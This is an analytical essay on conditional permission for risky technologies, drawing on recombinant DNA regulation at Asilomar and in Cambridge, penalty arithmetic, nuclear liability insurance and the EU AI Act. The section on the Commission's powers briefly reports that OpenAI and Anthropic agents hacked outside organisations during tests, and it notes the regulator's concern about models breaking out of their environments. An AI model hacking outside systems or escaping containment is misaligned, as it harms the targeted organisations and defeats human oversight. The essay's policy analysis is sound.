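The hospital could give its assistant more to do as evidence came in. Suppose clerks read 3,000 of its draft letters and found no serious error. By the rule of three, the hospital could be 95% confident that fewer than about one draft in 1,000 contained a serious error, and it might let the assistant send routine appointment reminders by itself. Clerks would still read one reminder in fifty, chosen at random. If they found one that sent a patient to the wrong clinic, the assistant would go back to only drafting letters.

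This is conditional trust, and it has five parts:

1. A limited first permission, small enough that society could bear the harm if the technology failed badly.
2. Stated conditions, clear enough for both sides to know when the developer has broken one.
3. Monitoring by someone other than the developer.
4. A rule, written in advance, for widening or narrowing the permission.
5. A real power to withdraw it, which takes legal authority, the technical means to stop the technology and some way of managing without it.

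Verification provides evidence about a company but doesn't give it permission to act, and an auditor who catches the company lying may have no power to stop it. Conditional trust allows a little use so that people can learn from it, which they can't do during a moratorium. One version is Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, in which the regulator controls only the scale.

In Baier's terms, the regulator relies on the developer's wish to keep its permission rather than on its good will, so it doesn't have to think well of the developer.

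### The scientists' pause and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually put the result, called recombinant DNA, into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copied it as it multiplied. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so some biologists feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

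In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues around the world to put off the experiments that worried it most. The request had no legal force, but nobody is known to have defied it. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to end the pause. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) summarised their agreement that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk.

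| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted entry; safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves; air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards; weakened bacteria |
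| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers and treated waste; rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

They put off a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. They also wanted precautions to be stricter at first and to change as scientists learned more, so rules for widening permission existed in outline from the beginning.

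The cleverest precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, so a spill would matter less even if a researcher was careless. A neighbour who doubted the scientists' care could still rely on the bacteria's weakness, provided that someone had tested it.

On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines for the scientists it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and graded the weakened bacteria from EK1 to EK3. Scientists who ignored them could lose their grants, but private companies did not have to follow them.

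### The citizens' board in Cambridge

On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a crowded public hearing on recombinant DNA. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the city. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 in July for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. It also voted to set up a review board.

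The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already made up their minds. His eight members included a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital, a public health nurse and a businessman who had once been mayor. Two of the eight were doctors, but the board's job was to judge the biologists' case.

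The board could hire consultants and ask for laboratory plans and reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. It heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Meanwhile the council extended the moratorium by three months.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories under added conditions. The main one required every P3 experiment to use bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 standard. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that the biologists George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's work. Meselson thought the EK2 requirement strict enough for P4 work. Daniel Hayes, who chaired the board, replied that federal officials might later move some P4 experiments down to P3,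 and the board wanted this precaution in place if they did.

The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, proposed a complete ban instead. When that failed, he joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's conditions (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). Councillor Barbara Ackerman said that if scientists couldn't work in their laboratories, they would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

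The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) had all five parts of a conditional permission. It banned experiments that required stricter containment than P3 with EK2. Laboratories had to train their staff, test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, check workers' intestines for escaped bacteria and report unusual illnesses. A city committee reviewed every proposal and could visit the laboratories. If the NIH lowered the containment required for an experiment below its 1976 level, the committee still had to approve the change. The fine for a violation was $200 a day, which Harvard could easily have paid, but the city's health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

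### How the rules were relaxed

In December 1977 scientists crowded into an NIH meeting on relaxing the federal guidelines for recombinant DNA research, according to *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977), an article in Harvard's student newspaper. Experience and new tests had made the worst fears look less likely. In one test, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and found the bacteria far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. A memoir by Fredrickson, who directed the NIH, dates the revision of the guidelines to 1976–78 and their "winding down" to 1979–81. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

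In November 1980 the Cambridge council brought its board back to study commercial manufacture using DNA, just after Biogen, a Swiss-based company, had announced plans for a site in the city (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The city had approved research but did not treat that as approval of a factory. It regulated commercial work in 1981, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

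Several circumstances made this easier than it would be with AI. Only a few laboratories did the work, and most depended on one agency's money. No hospital or business relied on recombinant DNA yet, so a seven-month halt did the public little harm. Researchers could also test the main fear directly, on mice. No serious accident happened, so nobody found out how well the city would have used its power to close a laboratory.

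Critics object that scientists decided what the argument was about. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that attendance was by invitation. Of the 155 participants, 21 came from the news media and the rest from research, government and industrial institutions. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* notes that nobody came from ethics, the social sciences, ecology, epidemiology or public-interest groups. The programme included a session on ethical and legal concerns, but the final statement dealt almost entirely with containment.

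Lewis (2009) defends this, arguing that Asilomar succeeded because its organisers kept to the one urgent problem that science could solve. That is probably true, but the conference didn't answer who would own the new organisms or whether anyone should alter human genes. Europeans were still arguing about ownership when modified crops arrived twenty years later. The Cambridge board didn't answer these questions either. Its members were independent of the scientists, but Sullivan had asked them only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city.

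### When a penalty can replace trust

Laboratories in Cambridge obeyed partly because they had more to lose from closure than they could gain by cheating. A developer that cares only about money will likewise comply if pL exceeds G, where G is what it gains by breaking a condition, p is the probability that regulators catch it, and L is what it then loses. If skipping a safety test would save it €200 million and regulators catch one breach in ten, L must exceed €2 billion to deter it.

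Under the EU's AI Act, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Whether that is enough to deter a company from a breach that would earn it €200 million depends on the company's size.

| Yearly turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed to deter the breach |
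|---|---|---|
| €5 billion | €150 million | No chance is high enough |
| €20 billion | €600 million | Above 33% |
| €67 billion | €2 billion | Above 10% |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | Above 2.2% |

The last row is roughly the position of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that Alphabet's maximum fine would exceed €9 billion. A smaller developer with an equally dangerous model has much less reason to fear a fine.

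These are maximums, and the Commission may impose far less. It opened proceedings against the social network X under another law in December 2023 and issued its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. Raising p is often more practical. If auditors caught half of all breaches, a loss of just over €400 million would be enough. Christoph puts the maximum fine for withholding information at 1% of turnover, but the Act's text allows 3%. The higher figure makes more sense, because a company would have good reason to hide a breach if the maximum fine for hiding it were only a third of the maximum for the breach itself.

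The gain from cheating, G, usually grows with the permission. In a small trial, a developer might gain only €1 million by cheating, so a potential loss of just over €10 million would deter it even if regulators caught only one breach in ten. Its good behaviour in the trial would be little evidence of how it would behave with €200 million at stake. Monitoring and penalties therefore have to increase at each stage, or a dishonest developer can simply wait until cheating is profitable.

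Fines can also discourage companies from reporting accidents. A company that discovers its model has escaped can report this and pay a fine F, or keep quiet and risk losing L with probability p. If it cares only about money, it will report only when F is less than pL. With p at 0.1 and L at €2 billion, the fine for a reported accident has to be below €200 million. If a regulator punished reported and concealed accidents equally, companies would soon report fewer accidents.

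### Nuclear insurance

A penalty can't deter a company from risking more damage than it could pay for. Insurance can make more money available, and American nuclear law has relied on it since 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that each nuclear site must have $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident does more damage, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $166 million per reactor. Including the insurance, the industry's liability is limited to about $16.3 billion, and Congress decides whether victims receive more. In exchange for this limit, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

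The largest claim so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The much larger Fukushima disaster did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, but liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be limited to about $48 billion, and owners would pay their shares over several years.

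The economist Anthony Heyes argues in a Cato Institute article (2002) that a liability cap weakens the incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because an operator that bears less of the loss will take less care. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the shared payment for the reactor that caused it would be less than 0.2% of the total. Legal Planet's *The Story of the Price-Anderson Act* (2011) adds that equal sharing gives no operator a financial reason to be safer than the others, because each owes the same amount no matter whose reactor melts down.

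The charge is right about the direction of the effect, but nobody knows its size. An operator also loses its own plant in a meltdown, and without a cap it might go bankrupt long before paying $100 billion. Sharing the cost gives each owner a reason to worry about its most careless competitor. After Three Mile Island, the American industry set up its own institute to inspect plants. Heyes found hardly any evidence on how the cap affects safety. He put its value to the industry at between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour and called the existing estimates, including his own, unreliable. The cap clearly leaves more of the work of keeping plants safe to the regulator, who can order a dangerous plant to shut down.

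Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the largest AI developers should be required to insure against catastrophes. An insurer could press developers to be careful, as fire insurers did with electrical equipment, but developers may take less care once somebody else will pay. Trout thinks the benefit could outweigh this risk if one specialised insurer, preferably owned jointly by its customers, covered only catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, a developer could not satisfy the requirement by buying a policy from its own subsidiary.

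The nuclear system would not transfer easily to AI. If five AI developers paid $166 million each, they would raise $830 million. To match the nuclear fund, each would have to pay about $3 billion. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an AI incident. Instruments can detect a radiation leak, but a developer could argue for years over whether its model or a human criminal was responsible for a cyberattack. Insurers also have little experience with AI on which to base premiums.

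### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act comes closest to conditional permission for frontier AI. Since 2 August, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, and *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary. *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers suitable safeguards, the Commission can make them binding.

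The EU AI Act doesn't start developers with a limited permission. They must assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models, but they don't need the Commission's approval before release and may offer a model to every European customer on the first day. The Commission can restrict a model later, but that will be harder than limiting it from the start.

By late August the European Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, which Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, calls its first regulatory move under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic received closer attention after their agents hacked outside organisations. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and demanded more, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Among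 other things, the Commission wanted to know whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings against the two companies could begin in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing their replies. The case is legally difficult because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can take a finished model off the market but has little say over a company's internal work.

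It also has few people to do the monitoring. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 people work on AI safety, barely more than one for each company that received a request.

### Companies' own release rules

Developers have also limited and widened permission themselves. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released four versions of increasing size over nine months while watching for harm. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. It applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

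Some companies release a model to selected users first. Pisonero Hernández mentions that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. In July, Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, announced a blueprint to help providers decide who gets advanced models and on what terms (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

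A company's own rules can cover stages that the law may not, including internal use, and the company can act on them much faster than a regulator could. But the company writes the conditions, judges whether it has met them and can change them. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the least careful company could lead others to weaken their conditions. OpenAI also set its own terms for this year's pauses. Making such rules binding would keep much of their speed and prevent companies from dropping them at will.

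### Whether anyone can still withdraw permission

| Permission | Who can withdraw it | What withdrawal would not reach |
|---|---|---|
| DNA research in Cambridge, 1977 | The city's health commissioner | Laboratories in other towns; organisms that had already escaped |
| An American nuclear plant | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Radiation already released; waste |
| An AI model on sale in the EU | The European Commission | Use elsewhere; copies people had already downloaded |
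| A model under a company's own rules | The company | Rival models; stolen or published copies |

The legal power to withdraw a model does little to deter cheating if the developer doubts that officials would use it. Suppose a developer would lose €10 billion if the Commission took its model off the European market, and the Commission catches one breach in ten. The expected loss is €1 billion, five times the €200 million the developer could gain by cheating. Now suppose hospitals, banks and tax offices depend on the model, and the developer thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that officials would withdraw it after catching a breach. The expected loss falls to €100 million, half the potential gain, so cheating becomes profitable.

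Permission is easier to withdraw when users have an alternative. Aviation authorities grounded all 387 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in March 2019, and the United States kept them grounded for 20 months. Airlines lost a lot of money, but they had other aircraft to fly. A tax office that uses AI could keep an alternative by paying a second supplier, employing enough people to handle urgent cases and practising the switch once a year. This would use up some of the savings from AI, so a government interested only in savings would be tempted to skip it.

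Officials can also narrow a permission without ending it, much as New York kept electric light but made the companies bury the wires. They could order a company to go back to last year's model or to turn off its agents' access to payments. Going back is possible only if the old model is still available and the systems that use it work with both versions.

None of this helps once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. A company can shut off a model on its own computers in minutes, but it can't delete copies from other people's computers. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. A government could forbid a hospital to use it, but a criminal would ignore the ban.

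Once a powerful model's weights are published, neither its developer nor a regulator can recall them. Before allowing publication, a regulator would therefore need to know what the model could do with every safeguard removed. OpenAI published the weights of each version of GPT-2, including the largest in November 2019. That model turned out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI could not have taken it back if it had been dangerous.
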